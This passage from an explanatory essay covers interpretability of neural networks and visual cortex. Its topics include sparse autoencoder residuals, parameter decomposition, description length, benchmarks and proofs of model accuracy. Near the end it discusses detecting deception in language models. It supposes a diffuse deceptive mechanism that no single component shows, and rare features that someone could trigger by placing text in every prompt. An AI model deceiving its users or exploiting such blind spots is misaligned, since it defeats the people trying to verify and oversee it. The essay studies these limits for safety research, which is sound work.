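Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v and outputs u scaled by the result. If the activation has no component along v, the output is zero. A matrix may have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't reproduce, and training pushes it towards zero.

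A second network then estimates the causal importance g of every subcomponent for every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. To check these estimates, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1 and compares the model's predictions with the original ones. A subcomponent with g = 1 has to stay fully on, while setting one with g = 0 anywhere from off to fully on should hardly change the predictions. Training chooses some of these multipliers at random and others adversarially, by searching for the allowed combination that changes the predictions most.

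The combinations matter because two subcomponents can cancel each other's effects. If one adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so both count as important. The same requirement rules out a trivial solution in which the method creates one component per text and uses it only for that text. Such a lookup table would reproduce the training data perfectly, but it would fail once the other components could switch on.

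Two further penalties keep the description short. One discourages many important subcomponents per token, and the other discourages subcomponents that are important too often, since these may combine several unrelated functions.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents across 24 matrices, and 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these, about 2%, were important for each token. Many had recognizable roles, such as responding to forms of "to be" or to words like "and" and "but". When they varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed. This is the result one would hope for if the subcomponents belong to the network, and it differs sharply from the result for transcoders.

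The method also found a computation shared between attention heads. Like many language models, this one has a head that mostly attends to the previous token. One pair of subcomponents produced this behaviour in that head and others in the same layer, and removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens wherever that attention had been at least moderately strong. The two subcomponents were important for 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, so the pair is not sparse, although it is simple to describe.

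Changing the unit doesn't eliminate the unexplained part. With every subcomponent fully on and only Δ missing, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the subcomponents that had any estimated importance, it predicted as well as the original had after 12%. The many parts rated unimportant for a token evidently matter together. When an adversary searched for damaging combinations of them, the KL divergence from the original predictions reached 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because an adversary can add up harmless interference from parts that the model isn't really using.

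The comparison with transcoders also depends on the training objective. Parameter decomposition gave better predictions for a given number of active parts when each method used its standard objective. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched the objectives, that general advantage disappeared, though their method did less badly than transcoders when tested on an objective it wasn't trained on. They also note that a short list of active weights doesn't explain how the nonlinear steps combine them. Nobody has shown that the method works on models as large as those people use.

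### Neurons or populations in cortex

The equivalent question in neuroscience is whether the neuron is the right unit. Under the neuron doctrine, the neuron is the basic unit of both structure and function in the nervous system. Because the 85% estimate for V1 treats neurons one at a time, it depends on this view.

Rafael Yuste argued in 2015 that the neuron doctrine reflects the methods of its time, when anatomists stained single cells and physiologists recorded from them one at a time. Recordings of many neurons have since shown that groups can act as units with properties that no single member has. Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham (2019) see a trend towards treating the population as the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) favour a view of cognition as movement through a space of population activity over a view of it as signals passing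 between particular neurons. The identity and connections of particular neurons are secondary in the view they favour.

Neurons in V1 prefer different orientations, and together they cover the full circle of possible angles. A physiologist can describe them one at a time, by listing each neuron's preferred angle, or describe the circle as a whole, by reading the angle from the entire population. Both descriptions can fit the same recordings equally well. Bhalla and colleagues compare their latents to these neurons because each latent responds most strongly at one place on a shape and more weakly nearby.

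If only the population mattered, the tuning of each neuron would be arbitrary. Rotating the axes of the activity space would turn every neuron's response into a mixture of several neurons' responses, without changing the distances between the patterns for different images. Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing tuning across brains and across artificial networks, for vision and hearing. They found that the systems consistently favoured certain axes, so the tuning of single units was more alike than it would be if the axes were arbitrary. They also argue that such axes can reduce the wiring that later stages need.

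This is good evidence against discarding single-unit tuning altogether, but it doesn't show that a neuron on a favoured axis represents one complete feature. The tiles on a circle could also be similar in every brain if wiring or the statistics of natural images favoured a particular way of dividing the circle.

### Recurrent inference

Olshausen's alternative keeps features but changes what produces a neuron's response. The standard model treats the response as the output of a filter followed by a few corrections. Olshausen's slides *What I think the other 85% is doing*, from the time of the 85% estimate, treat vision as inference, in which the cortex combines an ambiguous image with prior knowledge to find the image's likely causes. In this account, neurons reach an interpretation by influencing one another until their activity settles.

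For a sparse code, the activity a_i of neuron i changes according to

τ · da_i/dt = b_i − Σ_j C_ij a_j − S′(a_i).

Here b_i is the match between the image and the neuron's feature, C_ij is the overlap between features i and j, S′ is the slope of a penalty on activity, and the constant τ sets the speed. Suppose two features have length 1 and an overlap of 0.8, the image is the first feature, and the penalty has a slope of 0.1. The matches are then 1 and 0.8, so a model based only on filters predicts that both neurons will respond strongly. In the recurrent network, the first neuron settles at 0.9. This subtracts 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from the second neuron's input, and the remaining 0.08 is too small to overcome the penalty, so the second neuron is silent.

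This competition makes responses depart from a linear receptive field, as Olshausen and Field expected of a sparse code. It could be widespread in V1, since Olshausen estimates that a cat's V1 has about 25 times as many outputs as it needs to represent the image.

Recordings by Vinje and Gallant, which Olshausen's slides reproduce, are consistent with this account. When they extended a natural movie beyond the receptive field of one example V1 neuron, its selectivity index rose from 13% to 51%. With stimuli four times the diameter of the receptive field, the average information per spike was 1.85 times as high as with stimuli that only filled it. A suitable form of divisive normalization might have a similar effect, so the recordings don't establish that V1 performs inference.

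Olshausen also proposes a unit with two dimensions. In this version, each element of the image has an amplitude and a phase, which sets where its light and dark stripes lie. Its contribution to the image is

a(cos α · φ_R + sin α · φ_I),

where φ_R and φ_I are a pair of learned patterns, a is the amplitude and α is the phase. This element is a circle of the kind Olah allows, since changing a alters its strength and changing α alters its meaning. The energy model of complex cells keeps the amplitude and discards the phase. Olshausen suggests that V1 neurons may carry both, but he puts a question mark after the suggestion.

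His slides also list problems with the sparse model. The strengths of different features depend on each other, although the model assumes they are independent, and it isn't clear how to extend a linear model of images to several levels. A small change in the image can also greatly change which neurons are active. An experimenter recording from such a network would find single neurons unreliable indicators of the image, even if the network's interpretation of the scene stayed nearly the same.

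## What evidence would tell the four accounts apart?

Most findings so far fit at least two of the four accounts, but the accounts predict different results once researchers combine several kinds of observation. The table lists each account's predictions for the simple case in which that account explains the whole residual.

| Observation | Long tail | Noise | Dense computation | Wrong unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
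| Repeat the input | residual recurs | residual varies in cortex, recurs in a network | residual recurs if the internal state does | residual recurs |
| Widen the dictionary or add data | error keeps falling; old latents stay and rarer ones join them | error falls very slowly | error falls slowly or levels off | error falls as old latents split |
| Predict the residual from other variables | rare properties of the input each predict a part | nothing that the system uses predicts it | many variables together predict it | a few continuous variables, such as an angle, predict it |
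| Remove or swap the residual | output loses what depended on the rare properties | output stays the same | output changes on most inputs | output changes with the distance moved along a shape |
| Compare training runs or animals | common features recur; rare ones need more data | only the overall size and spread recur | the same space recurs | the same shape recurs, divided differently |
| Refit with a richer unit at equal description length | no gain | no gain | gain from a dense term | gain from shapes or groups, in the explained part too |

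If atomic features exist, larger dictionaries should keep the latents of smaller ones, as Peng and colleagues mostly found. They also examined hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and found that dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered every level best. If broad features only ever split as dictionaries grow, the largest dictionaries should have recovered the broad levels worst.

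### Why single tests fail

Several cells in each row are nearly the same. Repeating the input does not help distinguish the accounts in a network, and in cortex it cannot separate noise from hidden causes such as eye movements. A slow fall in error as dictionaries widen is consistent with noise, dense structure or curved shapes. A linear map can predict a missing feature, a dense term or shrinkage.

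Interpreting the new latents of a wider dictionary doesn't settle the matter either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who asked people to find a common pattern in the sentences that most activated a given direction in a language model. People found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. Automated scores have a similar weakness. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, dictionaries with largely random parts scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing specific facts, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A stricter test did detect the difference. Shi and colleagues report that random directions gave much worse control over a known circuit in GPT-2 small.

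A residual may also have several causes, which a test on the whole residual may not separate. Suppose later layers use one tenth of a residual to determine whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and the other nine tenths does nothing. Removing the whole residual would do as much damage as if all of it mattered. Similarly, a linear map that explains half of a residual's variance may predict one half perfectly, or predict all of it moderately well. Researchers therefore need to apply several tests to the same part of the residual.

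Anthropic's study of the J-space is an example, although it divided concept vectors rather than an autoencoder's residual. According to Shi and colleagues, the J-space part of a concept vector held a median of 6 to 7% of its variance. When the researchers swapped this part for another concept's, the other concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder had this effect in 5% of trials.

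### A long tail that looks Gaussian

Sparse features should affect the distribution of the residual's values. A feature that is usually off produces many zeros and a few large values, whereas Gaussian noise rarely produces values far from its mean. Excess kurtosis measures this difference. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3, which makes it zero for a Gaussian.

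Suppose a residual consists of N independent features, each active with probability p. When a feature is active, its coefficient comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Along some direction, each feature contributes its coefficient times the same weight w. One feature then has a variance of pw² and an average fourth power of 3pw⁴. Subtracting three times the squared variance gives 3p(1 − p)w⁴, a quantity that adds up over independent features, as the variance does. For all N features together,

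excess kurtosis = 3Np(1 − p)w⁴ / (Npw²)² = 3(1 − p)/(Np).

With p = 0.0001, a single feature has an excess kurtosis of about 30,000, which is easy to detect. If the residual is made up entirely of a million such features, about 100 are active at once and its excess kurtosis is 0.03. It then looks almost exactly like Gaussian noise.

An estimate of excess kurtosis from n Gaussian samples has a standard error of about √(24/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a value of 0.03 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs the value to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

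n = 24 × (2.8/0.03)² ≈ 210,000.

If the features have random directions, as in many artificial data sets, their weights along any one direction differ. This triples the excess kurtosis to 0.09 and reduces the sample needed to about 23,000.

Samples of this size are easy to collect from a language model; Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 activations. The test is impractical for a V1 neuron. If the image determines 31% of the variance, as in the macaque recordings by Cadena and colleagues, and the rest is Gaussian, the excess kurtosis falls from 0.03 to 0.03 × 0.31², or about 0.003. The experiment would then need 23 million presentations, which at 120 milliseconds each would take a month without a break. Random spiking makes the test even harder, because a Poisson count with a mean of 5 has an excess kurtosis of 0.2 by itself.

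Even a successful detection would not identify the cause. In the example with equal weights, the number of active features varies between inputs, typically by about 10 either side of 100. For any given number, the sum is exactly Gaussian, so all the excess kurtosis comes from changes in the number of active features. Gaussian noise whose variance changed in the same way would have an identical distribution, so no sample of values along this direction could distinguish the noise from the features.

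A researcher could reveal the tail of rare features by choosing inputs on which one of them is active. Suppose the residual has 768 dimensions, the features have random directions of length 1, and one feature represents a particular coffee shop. Along that feature's direction, the other 100 or so active features produce a variance of about 100/768, or 0.13. In passages that mention the shop, the feature's coefficient adds 1, so the variance rises almost ninefold to 1.13. Ten or twenty passages would show this if the researcher already knew the direction, and a few hundred should be enough to find the direction. If the residual were noise, its spread would be the same whether or not a passage mentioned the shop.

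Researchers can use this method to confirm many particular rare features, but not to count those that nobody has thought to test for.

### Description length as a criterion

The wrong-unit account is hard to test by comparing errors, because a flexible sparse dictionary can approximate a richer unit. In the earlier clock example, 28 latents reproduced more than 99% of the variance of a circle, and adding more could make the remaining error arbitrarily small. Conversely, a sufficiently flexible curve can pass near every point that three separate features produce, so someone who fitted it might report a single curved unit. A fair comparison has to penalize each model for its flexibility.

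Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to do this with minimum description length. They treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to another person. The sender transmits the dictionary once, and then the active latents and their coefficients for each activation. Among the dictionaries that reach the same error, the best is the one with the shortest total message. If L latents are active out of D, and each coefficient takes B bits, an activation needs at most about

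L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per coefficient, the total is 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. The paper gives 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The ordinary dictionary has the shortest code of the three, but the comparison is not quite fair, because that dictionary explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are lossless.

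Description length and sparsity can also favour different dictionaries. Suppose two independent features, A and B, are each active on 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version has fewer active latents on average, 0.19 compared with 0.20, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But reporting which latents are active takes 0.954 bits per input with three latents and 0.938 with two, so description length favours the two original features. If A and B nearly always occurred together, the three-latent version would have the shorter code.

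Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders of different widths with the same error. The widest autoencoders learned nearly complete digits, and the narrowest learned small fragments. An autoencoder of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

The criterion permits richer units. Ayonrinde and colleagues require only that a person can understand each unit separately and add up the explanations, and a group of latents that together span a plane can meet this requirement. For the clock, the two descriptions are equally long on each input. Naming one of 28 latents takes log₂ 28, or 4.8 bits, and giving the angle rounded to one of 28 positions takes the same number of bits and leaves the same error. The result therefore depends on a part of the description length that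 they leave out.

The difference lies in the dictionary. In 768 dimensions at 7 bits per entry, 28 directions take about 150,000 bits, while the two that define the circle's plane take about 11,000. Over a million inputs, the circle shortens the whole message by only about 3%. Ayonrinde and colleagues focus on the coefficients because the dictionary's share shrinks as the data grow, but a test of the wrong-unit account has to include the dictionary. The saving grows quickly with the number of dimensions in the shape. A shape with six independent coordinates, each divided into 28 steps, would need about 480 million tiles.

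The same calculation could distinguish a near-Gaussian tail made of sparse features from true Gaussian noise, which no dictionary could shorten in this way. With a million features and 100 active, the formula gives about 2,700 bits per token, half the number needed to send all 768 entries. The dictionary itself would take 5.4 billion bits, so using it would reduce the total only after about two million tokens, and researchers would first have to learn a million directions correctly.

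Even a short description of the activations may not describe the network. The shortest code for the names of the months might be a circle, even if the circle is only a by-product of correlations between words. Ayonrinde and colleagues partly allow for this by letting researchers compare descriptions at equal prediction loss for the model instead of equal reconstruction error. Encoding variation that later layers don't use would then lengthen the description without reducing the error.

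### A microprocessor with every transistor recorded

Better data may not be enough to identify the right unit. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. They used a simulation that reproduced the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could compare the results of standard neuroscience methods with the correct answer.

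"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn. Removing any of 1,565 had no effect, removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 mattered for only some games. These 385 perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need during start-up, though a neuroscientist might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

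Some transistors also appeared to be tuned to a stimulus. How often they switched on depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although the examples Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting that brightness. They then described the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six components, much as a feature model does. Some components followed the chip's clock or the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, both real parts of how the chip works. But the analysis did not reveal the registers that store numbers, the circuits that add them, or how these units fit together.

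Noise and missing data cannot explain this failure, because the simulation is deterministic and the recordings were complete. The experiment is therefore good evidence that removal, tuning and decomposition can all produce orderly results when the unit is wrong. It doesn't show how often this happens in brains. Jonas and Kording note that brains are slower and much more parallel than the processor, and that they evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. They did not measure how much activity their six components left unexplained, so the study has no figure to compare directly with the 85% estimate for V1.

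"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also suggests why the methods did so badly. Removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation, because starting a game uses many operations at once. The decomposition was linear, while transistors combine signals nonlinearly, so methods that account for nonlinearity might do better.

### Networks and data with known features

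Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that artificial networks are suitable for testing neuroscience's methods because researchers can observe and change everything in them. Interpretability researchers also need such tests, and often start with artificial activations whose features they chose themselves.

*SynthSAEBench* provides 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Some features tend to occur together, and some form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Its standard autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because a real model probably has more features than any dictionary can hold.

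Every feature in these data is a single direction and the activations contain no added noise, yet no autoencoder recovered the features perfectly. The best one scored 0.88 out of 1 for how accurately its latents detected features, while linear probes trained with the right answers scored 0.97. Dictionaries also perform worse than probes in language models, but because the same gap appears in data made entirely of sparse linear features, it is not evidence that a language model contains anything other than such features.

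*SynthSAEBench* goes further and concludes that the bottleneck is the autoencoder, not the hypothesis of linear features. This is true of its own data, but a real network could have both problems. The benchmark shows what goes wrong when the hypothesis is correct, but it cannot show that the hypothesis is correct for a language model.

It also shows that a flexible method can improve its score by fitting accidental overlaps between features. An autoencoder that selects latents one after another explained more variance than the other designs but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, which made the features overlap more, the autoencoder explained more variance and recovered the features even less well.

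The scores that researchers use on real models also need checking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares several of them with the true quality of autoencoders trained on the same artificial data. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary of true features with exact coefficients ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on one score, which measures the removal of misleading correlations. A latent can also have the right direction but fail to activate for its feature. In an experiment by Bal that Shi and colleagues describe, a degraded dictionary contained good matches for 22 known features, but up to 17 of the matching latents never activated when their feature was present.

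Small trained networks are more realistic because training, not the researcher, determines how they represent things. The chess dictionaries scored 0.48 on detecting properties of the board, while dictionaries for an untrained network of the same design scored 0.11. Most of the 0.48 therefore depends on something the trained network learned.

Even here, Shi and colleagues describe a misleading score. A dictionary scored 0.52 on reconstructing the position from an early layer, where the network had computed little about the board. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, which anyone could guess without following the game.

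Results from such systems apply elsewhere only as far as their assumptions hold. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how often they occur together or whether they are directions at all. *SynthSAEBench* suggests building artificial data on rival hypotheses and checking which version makes autoencoders behave as they do on language models. Testing the four accounts this way would mean generating data with a long tail of rare features, with Gaussian noise, with a dense term and with curved features, and comparing all the rows of the table together. A match would still be indirect evidence, since two different mixtures might produce the same behaviour.

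### A decisive experiment in a network

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that artificial networks give researchers more access and control than biological ones do. A researcher can replay an input exactly, record every activation and change any number. The main thing researchers lack is a list of the true features. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing the parts and testing the descriptions. When a test fails, either the description or the division into parts may be wrong, so an experiment on the residual should not depend on naming every part correctly.

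One suitable experiment swaps residuals between texts. The researcher keeps the dictionary's reconstruction of an activation but replaces the residual with one from another text, the donor. The donor might share one rare property with the original text, such as a mention of the same coffee shop, or a position on a known shape, such as the number of characters in the line so far. It might also share nothing in particular. The researcher then measures how the model's predictions change and how well it can answer questions about the shared property.

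If rare features make up the residual, only donors that mention the same shop should preserve the model's answers about it. If the residual is noise, the choice of donor should make no difference. If it comes from a dense computation, a donor that shares one property with the original text should help little, and the damage should shrink gradually as the two texts become more alike in many respects. If the dictionary has divided a shape into pieces, the damage should grow with the distance between the two positions on the shape.

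Each donor should have a residual of about the same size. The researcher should also make the change in small steps, since GPT-2's output responds to larger changes but not to small ones. The experiment needs to measure both the answers about the shop and the overall predictions, because an ordinary word may activate many rare features. Using a donor with the same shop can therefore preserve only the answers about the shop, and the overall predictions may still change a lot.

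To estimate how much of the residual each account explains, the researcher would refit it with more latents, a dense term and multidimensional shapes, allowing each the same number of bits. The researcher would first check that this refit assigns the shares correctly by testing it on artificial activations with a known mixture, say 10% rare features and 5% noise. The swaps would then show which fitted parts the network uses.

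### A decisive experiment in cortex

Experimenters cannot return a brain to an exact earlier state. Even recordings of 10,000 neurons leave out most of the visual cortex, and each animal can view only a limited number of images. Experimenters must therefore measure the hidden causes of neural activity in cortex that they could hold fixed in a network.

Suppose an experimenter records thousands of V1 neurons while precisely measuring the animal's eye position and filming its face and body. The animal sees 3,000 natural images twice each and another 100 images 50 times each, which takes about 90 minutes at half a second per presentation. The 100 images give accurate estimates of how much the neurons' responses vary between repeats. The other 3,000 add variety, so that a feature that occurs in one image in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among all 3,100.

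The first step is to give a model the image as it fell on the retina, together with the animal's movements. Any variation in a neuron's response to repeats of the same image that these inputs don't explain is the best candidate for noise. The part of the residual that recurs with the image can help separate the other three accounts. If rare features are responsible, a neuron's recurring residual should be close to zero for most images and large for a few, and new images resembling those few should produce it again. If the computation is dense, the residual should appear on most images, and the activity of many other neurons should help predict it. If the neuron is the wrong unit, a few variables that describe the whole population should predict the responses better than a list of single-neuron features of equal description length, and these variables should recur between animals even where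 the tuning of single neurons differs.

Another experiment could test whether the brain uses the activity that varies between repeats. Optogenetics makes neurons respond to light, so an experimenter can activate chosen cells. While an animal judges which of two similar images it sees, the experimenter could use light to add a pattern of activity recorded earlier as part of the residual. On other trials, the experimenter would add the same number of spikes in a shuffled pattern. If the residual is noise, both patterns should affect the animal's choices equally. If only the recorded pattern shifts choices in a consistent direction, later brain areas can use information in it.

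Finding a difference between the effects of two patterns would be more informative than finding none. The light reaches only some of the neurons and cannot reproduce their natural timing exactly, so two patterns that the brain normally distinguishes might have the same effect in the experiment.

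## What would each account mean for a complete mechanistic explanation?

Even if researchers knew how much of the residual each account covers, they could still disagree about whether an explanation that leaves a residual is complete. A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts and how they interact. People expect at least three things of a complete one. They may want it to reproduce all of the system's activity, to account for all the behaviour that interests them, or to show that the system lacks some mechanism, such as one that makes a language model deceive its users.

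An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. A copy of a network's weights reproduces every activation but explains nothing. The small circuits that Marks and colleagues found account for most of a model's choice of verb form while leaving out most of its activity.

Claims of absence are the hardest to establish, because a single overlooked mechanism makes them false. Testing behaviour isn't enough. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the probability that N random prompts reveal no failure is (1 − p)^N, which is about 5% when p = 3/N. A million prompts without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of three failures per million. At that rate, a model that answers 100 million prompts a day would fail 300 times a day.

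### Do more details make a better explanation?

Some critics of mechanistic explanation in philosophy argue that it implies every extra detail improves an explanation, which doesn't fit how scientists work. They usually target the philosopher Carl Craver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies holding this view and accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote his 2007 norm that a good explanation describes "all and only" the components relevant to the phenomenon.

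Which details are relevant depends on the question, and defenders of this view often phrase the question as a contrast. A physiologist might need only a neuron's receptive field and divisive normalization to explain why it fired 10 spikes for one image and 5 for another, but might need the state of individual synapses to explain why the third spike came after 212 milliseconds instead of 214. Leaving out a detail can even make an explanation more informative. "This cell responds to any vertical edge" covers more cases than "this cell responds to a vertical edge at 40% contrast".

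By Craver's norm, an explanation of a behaviour can be complete even if it omits activity that makes no difference to that behaviour. The norm is less helpful for showing that something is absent. To show that nothing in a network produces deception, a researcher has to consider every part that might contribute to it and can't dismiss any part as irrelevant beforehand.

### Does a trained network have a short description?

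Even the relevant details may be too many for a person to take in. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and they write that nobody they know feels they understand how it tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the problem with two games. Tic-tac-toe can be played out in 255,168 ways, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similar list for Go. They think the rules for playing Go well are heavy-tailed, meaning that whichever few a player follows, the remaining rules would still improve play considerably.

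Lillicrap and Kording trace this complexity to the world that a system learns about. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and such facts can't be derived from a general principle. A system that has learned thousands of these facts has to store them somehow, so any short description of the system would probably leave out too much to work. As evidence, they cite attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Researchers could not readily compress the networks below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed versions.

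Some neuroscientists hope to summarize the brain the way temperature and pressure summarize a gas, without following every atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison holds. Atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and may reflect events from the beginning of the animal's life.

However, a long description can still be usable if readers need only part of it, as with an encyclopedia. If a network stores its knowledge in separate parts, a researcher could explain one behaviour without understanding the rest. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is therefore stronger against a short working model of the whole network than against explanations of particular behaviours.

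They recommend studying how systems learn, because architectures and learning rules can be described briefly. But the training code isn't enough to determine which mechanisms a particular network learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) notes that networks with similar training and performance may have learned significantly different weights.

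### Consequences of the four accounts

If the residual is noise, a complete explanation of behaviour can leave much of the variance unexplained. In the macaque V1 recordings by Cadena and colleagues, the image determined 31% of the variance in single-trial responses. If the other 69% were noise that the brain doesn't use, a model that explained the 31% would cover everything V1 contributes to seeing those images. Lillicrap and Kording list high noise among the properties that might make brains easier to understand than artificial networks. But to rule out a mechanism in the residual, a researcher would also have to show that the noise remains harmless on unusual inputs. GPT-2's later layers, for example, hardly react to small random changes but do react to large ones.

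If the residual is a long tail of rare features, the features already found remain correct, and new ones only extend the list. Suppose 1,000 rare features each make a model fail on one prompt in a billion, so that it fails on one prompt in a million overall. Finding 900 of them reduces the unexplained failures to one prompt in ten million. The account of the model's behaviour improves, but a researcher who claims that no dangerous features remain is wrong until someone has found all 1,000. Olah thinks some features may be too rare ever to find. Someone who knows what text activates a rare feature can also put that text in every prompt, so its rarity in ordinary text offers little protection.

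Dense computation requires a different kind of description, such as an equation for a whole population of neurons. Such an equation can be short, as in divisive normalization. But a dense computation may depend on a separate weight for every pair of components, in which case describing 1,000 components would take about 500,000 weights.

A dense mechanism may also have no single part for a researcher to look for. Enumerative safety is a proposal to make AI safe by listing every type of feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that deception could be so diffuse that no part of the model is deceptive. For example, 1,000 components might each push a model towards a false answer by 0.01. Together they push by 10, enough to overturn a lead of 5 for the true answer, but removing any one of them changes almost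 nothing.

If the unit is wrong, researchers have to redescribe the part they had already explained, even though their predictions about it remain as accurate as before. Olah argued that this could mean a small adjustment if features still add together, but a fresh start if they don't. Using the wrong unit can also lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a system lacks an ability. No single transistor in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied is an adder, so someone who checked them one by one would conclude that the chip cannot add.

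### Proofs that assume the worst

A researcher who can't explain the remainder may still be able to prove a limit on its effect. Gross and colleagues tried this by proving that small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, reach at least a certain accuracy. The networks read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. They trained 151 networks from different random starting values, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

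Each network has one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one. The head copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually determines the output.

A proof here is mainly a calculation on the weights that gives a minimum accuracy the network is certain to reach. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This requires no understanding of the network, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way. Shorter proofs use an explanation of the network to cover many inputs at once. For example, Gross and colleagues show that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers.

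The proof sets whatever the explanation leaves out to the values that would reduce accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It is much stricter than setting error nodes to their average.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
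| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column measures the remainder without using variance. It counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is correct. Checking every input leaves 2³⁰ numbers to measure, or 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

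The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and guarantees nearly the same accuracy. As the proofs get shorter still, the guarantees weaken quickly, even though the networks are just as accurate. A better explanation helps when proof length is fixed, since the guarantee tended to be stronger where the simplified version of attention was closer to what the network computed.

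Small errors with no known structure were the main obstacle. The network calculates its attention scores by multiplying several matrices. One pattern in the product, in which attention rises with the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole product with this pattern causes little error. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix before multiplying. But they didn't know how the leftover pieces interact, so they had to assume the worst combination. The error bound they could prove was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

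Such errors can compound through a deep network. If each layer might enlarge an earlier error by 10%, 50 layers might enlarge it 117-fold, even if in practice the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors don't build up. Noise is therefore the easiest residual to leave out of an explanation of behaviour, but one of the hardest to handle in a proof.

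### Arguments that assume randomness

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace these worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones for typical cases. They cite a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on the presumption of independence. In a heuristic argument based on this presumption, researchers treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, then revise the estimate.

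Suppose the explained part of a network gives the correct answer a lead of 3, and 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1. In the worst case they subtract 10, so a proof cannot guarantee that the network gives the correct answer. If each term is equally likely to add or subtract, independently of the others, their sum has a standard deviation of 1, and the network is wrong in only about one case in 1,000.

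This default means accepting the noise account until there is evidence against it. If a rare feature made all 100 terms negative on one input in a million, the network would fail on every such input, but its overall accuracy would hardly change. Heuristic arguments are therefore better for estimating average behaviour than for showing that a mechanism is absent.

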